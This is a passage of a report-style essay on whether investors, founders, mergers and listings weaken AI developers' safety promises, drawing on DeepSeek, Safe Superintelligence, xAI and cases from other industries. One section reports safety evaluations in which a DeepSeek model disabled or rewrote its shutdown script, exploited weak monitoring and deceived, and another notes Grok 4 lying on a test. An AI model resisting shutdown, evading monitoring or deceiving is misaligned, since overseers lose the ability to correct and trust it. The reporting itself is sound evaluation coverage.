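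DeepSeek's investors faced unusually strict terms. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, says that they had to invest through entities that Liang held, give up their votes, and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Only the state's AI investment fund was exempt, which suggests that a Chinese founder who can dictate terms to other investors still has to deal with the government. The fund had put in about 1 billion yuan, a quarter of one per cent of DeepSeek's value at the time, while Tencent had accepted the conditions on ten times as much.

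Liang met investors for nearly four hours around the time of the round, and 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, describes a transcript of the meeting obtained by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request to confirm it. Liang told the investors that the company existed to build AGI and that products were a by-product. He wanted only a "reasonable profit", which he defined as recovering the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months, and he had once cut a model's price to a quarter of its original level because his staff thought it too high. (Servers usually last for several years, so this restraint leaves room for a handsome return.)

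He also named one interest he would never compromise on, keeping his team together. Losing staff had been DeepSeek's greatest risk, and the funding round had reduced it by giving employees share options. So even a founder with a hedge fund behind him needed an incentive that only a company with a market value can offer. Whatever rights DeepSeek's investors signed away, its employees now have an interest in the company's value, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

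One investor in the negotiations told Yicai that his firm decided not to invest because DeepSeek disclosed too little, including about how investors would eventually sell their stakes. Still, in October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. State investors supplied 27% of this round, up from 2% of the first. DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through, reportedly because Nvidia's chips were becoming more expensive and it feared that an AI bubble might burst.

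The second-round investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Together with the outside investors from the first round, they own roughly a quarter of the company. According to the article, attention has turned to whether DeepSeek can deliver "matching commercial results".

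DeepSeek may also soon have a deadline for going public. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company is speeding up preparations to list in Shanghai early in 2027. A listing then would release the first investors about four years before their five-year lock-up ends in 2031. They can't vote for a listing, but they have a strong reason to urge one, as do employees with options.

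### What DeepSeek's tests show

DeepSeek published some safety results while High-Flyer was still funding it. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate without filters, similar to that of an older OpenAI model, and much better with them. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

Outside tests in 2026 found a more worrying form of the same weakness. In October, a Chinese AI safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model could still switch off a shutdown program, exploit weak monitoring and follow instructions to deceive during long tasks.

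A fuller evaluation followed on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia, a Chinese safety organisation, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. In one test the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The higher rate is the relevant one for anybody running a downloaded copy, though both rates come from an artificial test and don't predict how often a model would resist a real shutdown.

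A week later DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will sort its unreleased models into three risk tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the policy can restrict the release of weights. A model that passes review for DeepSeek's website will need separate approval before anyone can download it.

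That is a real concession. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors in July he would probably keep DeepSeek's best models open, and a developer can't recall weights once it has released them. But DeepSeek will judge each model partly by comparing it with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. That standard can loosen as rivals' models become more dangerous, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival is reckless.

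DeepSeek promised least about safety while it answered only to Liang, and it published its most detailed pledge after raising about $20 billion from outside investors. This doesn't fit easily with the view that investors weaken safety pledges. But nothing shows that the investors asked for the policy. DeepSeek may have published it because its models had become more capable or because it was about to list its shares. Still, investors and regulators want to see documents that a founder spending his own money doesn't have to write.

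Liang can also change the policy. The Concordia evaluation is better evidence of good faith than the policy, because DeepSeek gave up control of the results just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It has not promised to give up that control for every model.

### Safe Superintelligence and its patient investors

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Sutskever had left OpenAI a month earlier, Levy had worked with him there, and Gross had led AI projects at Apple. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Their founding statement said that SSI's business model meant "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It also said that they would develop the technology as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains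 ahead".

Unlike Liang, SSI's founders had no hedge fund. They depended on investors from the start, and the investors' patience protected them. In September 2024 Gross told Reuters that the company wanted backers who understood its mission and accepted that it would spend a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market.

Investors accepted this even though SSI had no revenue. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese report, lists a first round of $1 billion, which valued SSI at $5 billion, and another $2 billion in spring 2025, when its value reached about $30 billion. By July 2026 the data firm PitchBook put the total raised at $7 billion. The two rounds account for less than half of that, so outsiders can't say with confidence who supplied most of SSI's money.

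According to press reports, Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and Sutskever refused. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, much as Microsoft had offered to hire Altman in 2023. Sutskever took over as chief executive and said SSI was flattered by the attention but wanted to see its work through.

Sutskever's refusal to sell to Meta is the best evidence in SSI's favour. Early investors' stakes had grown about sixfold in value in seven months, and a sale could have turned that gain into cash or listed shares. An ordinary venture-backed company would have found such an offer hard to reject. Whatever rights SSI's investors have, they did not or could not make him sell.

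Independence does not guarantee safety, though, and safety is much harder to see from outside because SSI's research is secret. Outsiders can count the people who list SSI as their employer on LinkedIn (33 in July 2026), read about its investors and estimate its value. The founders promised that safety would stay ahead of capability, but they gave no test, threshold or date for checking whether it had. Outsiders are very unlikely to catch SSI breaking that promise, so its p is close to zero.

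SSI gave the chipmaker Nvidia rare access to its confidential research before Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026. Several news organisations put the investment at $5 billion, though neither company has published the terms. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. An independent evaluator would need the same kind of access, but Nvidia presumably wanted to know whether the research would work and how much hardware it would use. It had no obvious reason to ask whether SSI should slow down, and it has told the public nothing about safety.

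SSI has also become less firm about its plan to release no products before superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said SSI might change course if progress took longer than expected, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might be close to revealing a product.

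Sutskever's second reason is a reasonable safety argument, since people prepare better for a technology they have seen. He also gave it eight months before Nvidia's investment, so Nvidia can't have prompted it. But the couple of years that Gross had asked for ended in September 2026. A product release at about this time could mean that Sutskever has come to believe in gradual release or that his investors are losing patience, and SSI has published nothing that would help outsiders tell which.

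### xAI's disappearing legal status

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. The next month the company became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Future of Life Institute found that xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 to end this status, and did not announce the change.

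xAI then told a court the opposite. When it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, it described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it repeated the claim in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. In that lawsuit, Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose.

The press did not report that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation until August 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute still listed it as one in an index that grades AI companies partly on their governance. If specialists can overlook the loss of a legal safeguard for 14 months, customers and the public are unlikely to notice it.

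How much protection xAI gave up is less certain. According to the July index, Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission, which would make Nevada's form stronger than Delaware's. But the index cites news items, not the statute, for this claim, and benefit-corporation laws generally leave enforcement to shareholders and directors. At a minimum, xAI no longer has to produce the annual benefit reports that Nevada requires.

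Musk controlled xAI, but it also had outside investors. It announced $6 billion of new funding from venture firms and others in the same month that it dropped its PBC status. No public evidence shows that the investors asked for an ordinary corporation, though the timing might suggest that they wanted one. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have both raised far more as PBCs.

### From xAI to SpaceX

In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with X, his social network, in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June.

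| Step | Who could have objected |
|---|---|
| May 2024: xAI drops its benefit status | Shareholders, if they knew and had enough votes |
| March 2025: merger with X | Directors and shareholders of two companies that Musk controlled |
| May 2025: xAI misses its deadline for a safety framework | Anyone, but nobody had a legal right to enforce it |
| February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI | Shareholders again, and competition authorities |
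| June 2026: SpaceX lists | Securities regulators, on disclosure, and buyers, by staying away |

Competition authorities, securities regulators and investors were not responsible for protecting xAI's safety pledges when it merged with X. Competition authorities assess whether a merger harms customers, and securities regulators assess whether a company has told investors enough. One xAI investor told reporters at the time that Musk had not asked investors for their approval. Investors who disliked the deal could have sued over the price, since Musk was on both sides, but a court would not have considered whether the new company would test its models.

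When SpaceX acquired xAI, it put the company in much the same position as DeepMind inside Google. xAI's promises now depend on a parent company whose main business is not AI, and Musk held a large majority of the votes at SpaceX too.

The listing may have given outsiders more power over xAI than they had before, though they still cannot outvote Musk or make him promise anything. Buyers of SpaceX's shares can sue if the company's prospectus misled them about an important fact, as buyers of Anthropic's shares can. They could therefore challenge a false statement about xAI's legal form or its safety tests. xAI's earlier error about its status appeared in court papers and misled no public investors.

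### The safety framework that came late

xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, as Google did, and so promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris the following February. On 10 February 2025 it produced a draft. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months.

xAI missed the 10 May deadline for the new version and gave no explanation. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, drew attention to the lapse but could do nothing else. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Researchers at rival developers publicly criticised the omission.

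xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, 102 days late, along with a safety report on Grok 4. The framework sets numerical limits, which many such policies lack, but some of them are undemanding. For example, xAI requires that a model it deploys lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they do not believe. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, so it passed.

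Competition explains the delay in publishing the framework better than pressure from investors does. xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so it put its researchers to work on the next model. Impatient investors might have approved, but Musk already wanted to move quickly. Because he controlled the company, investors who wanted the framework published on time could not have forced him to publish it.

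### What would bind a founder

A founder whom no one can overrule can keep a promise for years at a loss or drop it overnight, and outsiders can't tell in advance which will happen. Sutskever used that freedom to turn down Meta, and Musk used it to end xAI's public benefit status without announcing it. No contract or voting rule determines what either man will do next, so outsiders have to judge his character to predict it.

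Founders can give up some of this freedom. Anthropic's founders hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the general votes, yet they let a trust elect most of the company's directors. A founder could also sign a contract like Cedar's, or give an outside body the right to publish test results without permission. DeepSeek once did something like this with Concordia.

A founder can make a binding commitment that still allows for changes, for example by agreeing to announce each one 90 days ahead and explain it to an evaluator. None of the three developers has promised even this. Allowing for changes addresses the usual objection to binding commitments, which is that the founder may regret them. Anthropic decided its 2023 thresholds were badly designed, and Sutskever may be right that releasing early versions is safer than releasing none. A promise that nobody could alter would have forced Anthropic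 and Safe Superintelligence to act on old ideas.

Dates and numbers also make a promise easier to check. Because xAI named a deadline, outsiders know that it broke its promise, whereas no one has shown that SSI broke its vaguer one. Critics who judge developers by their broken promises can therefore penalize those that made specific commitments.

The law can bind a founder who has made no voluntary commitments. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The rule doesn't need shareholders' agreement, so it applies to Musk as much as to a company with a cautious board. But the penalty is small compared with the $300 million that Cedar's three months of tests would cost, so a founder who no longer cared about the promise would skip the tests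 and pay the penalty.

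## What new owners did to promises outside AI

Few leading AI developers have been bought after making safety promises, but Google's purchase of DeepMind and SpaceX's purchase of xAI are two examples. Sales and stock-market listings have been much more numerous in other industries. Ben & Jerry's put its promises in a contract with its buyer, Etsy relied on a certificate and a stated culture, and WhatsApp gave its users public assurances.

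### The contract Ben & Jerry's signed

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used the ice cream maker to campaign on social causes. Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 for $43.60 a share, or $326 million, according to Just Food. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) describes a popular legend that corporate law forced the directors to accept Unilever's generous bid.

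Most Delaware boards must seek the best price when they sell control of a company, but a judge has now exempted the boards of public benefit corporations (PBCs), according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both PBCs, could therefore choose a lower bidder who would keep their safety pledges, though nothing obliges them to.

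The full agreement became public in a court filing, Cohen (2022), *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. The agreement gave Ben & Jerry's a board of 11. Unilever named one director and chose the chief executive, who also had a seat. Seven directors were members of the old board or people those members picked, and a company called Meadowbrook Lane named the other two. Unilever had to elect the candidates these two groups proposed, and could remove one of the nine only if a majority of that director's group asked.

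The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing material or licensing the name if a majority reasonably found that this would compromise the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations. It could replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board, and it made the final decision on the annual business plan.

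These were strong powers for the board of a wholly owned subsidiary, but enforcement was the weak point. Once the sale closed, the parties to the contract were Ben & Jerry's and its new owner, Unilever's American subsidiary. The agreement gave a few other people the right to enforce particular terms.

| Term | Who else could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Election and removal of directors | Directors in office just before the breach, and rejected nominees |
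| Staff benefits, job protection, a base in Vermont, and a fund for socially minded suppliers | Two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together |
| A one-time gift of at least $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The foundation |
| Yearly charitable contributions | Nobody |
| The board's authority over the social mission and the brand | Nobody |

Food Online (2000) reported in April that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, to protect the social mission. Under the agreement as restated that July, Morgan and Furman could recover their legal fees, but their rights did not cover the mission.

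### The dispute over the West Bank

The arrangement worked for about two decades. Greenfield later wrote that the company had spoken out on peace, justice and human rights for more than 20 years under Unilever. Unilever had a commercial reason to allow this, because many customers bought the ice cream partly for its politics.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank because doing so was "inconsistent with our values". In June 2022 its owner, Unilever, got around the decision by transferring the Israeli business to the local licensee. Ben & Jerry's board could veto actions by the company's chief executive, but Unilever had made this deal itself.

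Ben & Jerry's sued in July, after the transfer had closed, and asked for an order to stop the licensee's sales. It argued that the new owner might put messages on the product that contradicted Ben & Jerry's mission, and that customers would be confused. According to Food Dive, Judge Andrew Carter refused the order because the harm was "too speculative". An AI developer's guardians would face a similar difficulty if they asked a court to stop a launch, since they too would be describing harm that had not happened yet.

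The two sides settled that year, so no court decided who was right. In February 2024 Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, still sounded tolerant of the independent board, saying that "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024). That November, less than two years after the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and breaking the settlement.

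By then the board's independence was costing Unilever money. Unilever complained that the controversy had barred it from contracts with US state agencies, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Unilever slams Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (2025). In the earlier inequality, C had risen for Unilever, while the directors who made the decisions bore almost none of it. That separation makes an independent board useful, but it also gives an owner a reason to get rid of the board.

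### After the ice cream business separated

In March 2024, Unilever announced that it would split off its ice cream division. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, notes that this immediately raised questions about the future of Ben & Jerry's. The section of the 2000 agreement on the board's powers gave the board no vote on a new parent.

Greenfield resigned in September 2025. In a letter that Fortune (2025) quotes, he wrote that the agreement had protected the mission "in perpetuity" and that the independence it created was gone. That December, Unilever spun off The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which included Ben & Jerry's, and kept a stake of just under 20%.

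About a week later, Ben & Jerry's introduced nine-year term limits for directors. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that the limits removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007 and had said she would not resign under pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had left by late January. The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

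The contract barred the owner from removing independent directors on its own initiative, and a retroactive rule that makes them ineligible has the same effect as removing them. Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement and "standard corporate governance" (VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Term limits are common, and 18 years is a long time to sit on a board. Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, and she is suing for defamation (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)).

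Because of the weakness in the contract, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026. He held that the independent directors and the foundation could not sue on the company's behalf. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his finding that the board's listed powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". The judge acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board.

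Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors can still challenge the new board eligibility rules. They can also sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement ($2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers). Claims about money and board seats therefore did better than claims about the mission. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant, so the change of parent did not by itself end the case.

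Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and a plan to replace its foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, which Magnum calls a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The 2000 agreement guaranteed yearly contributions to the foundation for only ten years. After that, they depended on the foundation's work remaining "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

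The brand still campaigns, and its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, commented publicly on democracy before the midterm elections. Its sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026. But the independent directors have lost the power to take positions the owner dislikes, which were the only positions they needed a contract to protect.

The serious conflict began in 2021 under Unilever, which had signed the agreement, more than four years before the spin-off, so the change of owner does not fully explain it. The contract held for about 20 years while keeping it required little of Unilever. After that, it slowed Unilever down, led to one settlement and left some claims open. Etsy and WhatsApp had less protection than this.

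### Etsy's certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012. The nonprofit B Lab gives this certification to companies that pass its assessment of how they treat workers, communities and the environment. The certification is separate from the PBC, which is a legal form, but B Lab requires certified companies to adopt a suitable legal form where state law offers one. Delaware, where Etsy was incorporated, introduced the PBC in 2013, so Etsy had a few years to convert.

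Etsy listed on the Nasdaq in April 2015 without doing so. The shares sold for $16 in the offering and closed at $30 on the first day, then fell below $16 and stayed there for most of the next two years. Chad Dickerson, the chief executive, had told investors that Etsy would keep its values after listing, and it spent generously on staff benefits and social programmes.

In May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy's shares, published its criticism of the company's spending and urged the board to consider a sale. Etsy announced the same day that it was replacing Dickerson with Josh Silverman, one of its directors, and cutting about 80 jobs. Two larger investment firms, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed that they had bought substantial stakes. In June Etsy announced about 140 more cuts. The two rounds removed more than a fifth of its workforce, including the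 team that had coordinated its social and environmental work.

That November, Etsy said it would not become a PBC, and it let its certification lapse. Delaware law at the time required holders of two-thirds of Etsy's outstanding shares to approve a conversion, and few listed companies had tried one.

The investors had a reasonable case. Etsy was spending heavily for its size, and its sellers would not have benefited if it had failed. Sales on the site rose from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $3.9 billion in 2018. Etsy also kept some environmental goals and later paid to offset the emissions from its deliveries. It was more open about its change of course than xAI, which lost its benefit status without announcing it.

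A 2% shareholder could help start all this because nothing in Etsy's capital structure prevented it. Etsy had one class of voting stock, no controlling founder and a share price that made its managers look weak. The certificate gave nobody a right to sue, and B Lab could only penalize Etsy by withdrawing it. Anthropic's public shareholders could not do what Etsy's shareholder did, because Anthropic's founders and trustees choose every director. A developer with a voluntary safety certificate and ordinary shares would be much more exposed to this kind of shareholder pressure.

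### WhatsApp's assurances to its users

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009. They disliked advertising and explained in a 2012 blog post why they would not sell ads. WhatsApp charged some users a dollar a year and collected little information about them.

Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014 for $19 billion in cash and shares. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum assured users that the company would stay independent and that nothing would change for them. In March he wrote again to deny that Facebook would start harvesting their data.

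On 10 April 2014 Jessica Rich, who ran the consumer protection bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, wrote to both companies about those statements. She warned that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the sale and that breaking them could violate the FTC Act and an earlier FTC order against Facebook. The companies would need users' clear consent before using existing data in ways that contradicted those promises. For data collected later, Rich only recommended letting users opt out or reminding them that they could leave.

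In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to help Facebook target advertisements. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for this purpose, but WhatsApp would still share it, and new users could not opt out. Privacy groups complained to the FTC, which brought no public case over the change. Under pressure from European regulators, Facebook paused its use of the data for advertising in Europe that November.

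In May 2017, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it incorrect or misleading information during the 2014 merger review, not for breaking the promise to users. Facebook had told the Commission twice, in the form notifying the merger and in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match Facebook accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically. The Commission found that this was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. The decision did not concern privacy law or order the companies to stop sharing data, and it left the approval of the merger in force.

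The fine was about $120 million at the exchange rate of the time, or 0.6% of the $19 billion purchase price. A buyer that expected to pay it would hardly have changed its bid.

In a 2018 interview with Forbes, Acton described a clause that would release all of the founders' unvested shares if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. When he tried to use it, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring the possibility. Acton did not fight them. He left in 2017, before all his shares had vested, and gave up about $850 million. Koum left the following year. In June 2025, 11 years after the sale, WhatsApp announced advertisements in its Updates tab.

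The clause could have paid the founders, but it gave users nothing, and it depended on two people who might resign or settle. The regulators' results also matter for AI, because a false statement of fact to a merger authority brought a small but certain penalty, while a promise about future conduct brought a warning letter. If a company buying an AI developer told a regulator that it could not merge the two companies' training data, and its engineers already knew how, the European precedent would apply. The precedent would help much less if the company said it intended to keep the developer's safety team and later changed its mind.

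### Private equity and deaths in nursing homes

Three companies are too few to show how often new owners break promises, especially when those companies became well known because of the conflict. Health care studies cover hundreds of ownership changes and measure what happened to patients.

Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta (2024) studied private equity purchases of American nursing homes in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. Private equity firms usually buy whole companies, partly with borrowed money, and aim to sell them within several years. The researchers identified about 1,700 homes that such firms had bought and used the records of short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

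The homes tended to take healthier patients after a purchase, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. The researchers instead used the distance between patients and homes. Patients usually choose a home close to where they live, so someone whose nearest home belongs to a private equity firm is more likely to enter a home owned by one than a similar person a few miles away. If distance affects health only through the choice of home, comparing such patients isolates the effect of ownership.

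By this method, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the risk of death during the stay and the following 90 days by 11%. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 10% increase, or about 20,000 additional deaths over 12 years. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell after purchases, which may explain the harm. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and the researchers describe the overall effects of private equity as nuanced.

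Patients and their families can't easily see whether a nursing home has enough nurses, just as outsiders can't see whether an AI developer has finished its tests. An owner can therefore spend less on these things without losing customers.

The form of ownership is much less similar. Private equity firms choose the managers of the companies they buy, whereas most investors in Anthropic and DeepSeek have little or no vote. Debt is the closer parallel, because a nursing home that must pay interest has less money for extra nurses, and Anthropic's chip notes carry 9% interest. The 11% figure should not be applied to AI. The more useful finding is that the new owners cut staff whose work customers could not observe.

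### Hospitals after a change of ownership

The evidence from hospitals is less consistent. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved more at the hospitals that converted, but death rates among their Medicare patients and their quality of care on standard measures did not change noticeably relative to the others.

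An earlier study by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002) found that deaths rose in the first year or two after a conversion to for-profit ownership, while staffing fell and profits increased. The harm then became much smaller. An average over many years can hide a short, dangerous period like this one, so an AI developer may need the closest watching during its first launches after a change of control.

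One explanation for the small long-run effect is that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals already behaved alike, because they competed for the same patients, received the same Medicare payments and needed the same licences. Similarly, several AI developers with different legal forms loosened their safeguards in response to the same competitors. But ownership could matter more for AI developers because the law requires less of them. A hospital still faces inspections and malpractice suits after it changes hands, while an AI developer's safety practices depend much more on what it has chosen to promise.

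Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals. Complications that patients acquired in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by about 25% at the purchased hospitals relative to the comparison group. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the purchased hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere.

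Kannan, Song and colleagues (2025) then studied emergency departments and intensive care units. After a purchase, hospitals spent less on salaries in both. Deaths in the emergency departments rose by about 13%, or seven more deaths per 10,000 visits, an increase that was not visible in total in-hospital deaths.

### Stock listings and research

Listing a company on a stock exchange usually leaves its managers in place, so the effects may be subtler. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) studied American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, of which 1,488 went ahead and 323 withdrew.

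Companies that withdraw their filings may already be weaker. To address this, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A fall in the market makes a company more likely to withdraw but should have little to do with the quality of its research years later, so it works somewhat like random assignment.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but their in-house patents received about 40% fewer citations over the next five years. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

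Safety research might suffer in the same way, because it is exploratory and its best people have other job offers. But patent citations are weak evidence of whether a model is safe, and most of these companies listed when they were far smaller than today's AI developers. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu (2017) also found that in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, listed companies had more and better patents than private ones. AI development relies on outside finance to an extreme degree, so a listing could as easily fund safety research as crowd it out.

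Brady reports that at the end of November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards first. He said no incident had prompted the decision. This one case counts against the idea that a listing makes any voluntary pause impossible, and against reading Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Unlike at most of the companies in Bernstein's study, public shareholders at Anthropic can't outvote the founders.

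### When the harm is rare

The health studies can detect a new owner's effect on deaths because deaths are common enough among patients. Suppose that 15% of patients at ordinary nursing homes die within a given period and that a new owner raises this by 11%, to 16.65%. In a simple randomised comparison, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, and Medicare has records on millions.

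Suppose, using invented figures, that a cautious AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a different kind of owner doubles it to 2%. The same test would need about 2,300 years of operation from each group, or 230 years with ten developers in each. In that time, the riskier group would cause about 46 catastrophes on average.

So a few years without a disaster after an AI developer changes hands would be very weak evidence about whether its new owner had made it more dangerous. The evidence is weaker still because a stolen model or a hidden flaw might cause harm years after the decision that allowed it, possibly under yet another owner. By contrast, a nursing home patient's death usually follows poor care within months.

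Researchers can instead measure what changes before the harm occurs, as the health studies did with nursing hours, falls and infections. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be the number of safety staff, their share of computing power, the length of testing before each launch and the number of serious failures that testers find. These measures can mislead, because a developer can lengthen its tests without improving them, and fewer reported failures may mean that nobody is looking for them. Researchers would also need figures from before the change of ownership, which most developers do not publish.

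## Whether a promise of notice before an ownership change can be enforced

People who want to stop the sale of an AI developer, or record how the developer behaves before it, need to know about the sale in advance. An advance-notice pledge is a promise to tell a named party, or the public, before a company's ownership or control changes. OpenAI made an unusually detailed pledge of this kind in the agreement its nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025, the day before the company's recapitalization.

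Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the mission in the PBC's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of OpenAI Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

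California must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a sale, which should be long before the sale closes. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval even to sign a binding agreement to sell the company. If OpenAI follows both requirements, California will learn of a takeover three weeks before the buyer has a contract to defend in court.

### When the 21 days begin

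The rules in paragraph 20 come from the state's regulations on charities. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend or holiday counts as filed on the next business day. A notice that lacks any of the required information doesn't count as filed, so the nonprofit can't start the notice period with a one-page letter and send the details later.

The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* requires a notice to include all material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to go ahead with a transaction, including "known or anticipated opposition". If OpenAI's safety researchers had objected to a buyer, the nonprofit would have to disclose it. When someone connected with the charity might profit, the notice must also give the price, the estimated market value, and the alternatives the board considered and rejected.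 The attorney general's office emails a receipt, which does not confirm that the notice is complete.

The office can hire experts to review the transaction, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. This matters because a state charity regulator is unlikely to employ anyone who can value an AI developer or judge a buyer's plans for testing models.

Notices filed under the regulations go into a public file on the charity, though the attorney general can leave out trade secrets and other confidential papers if the sender asks. Outsiders might therefore be able to read a notice filed under paragraph 19. However, a buyer would surely ask for secrecy, and the regulations set no deadline for adding a notice to the file.

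### An invented sale, day by day

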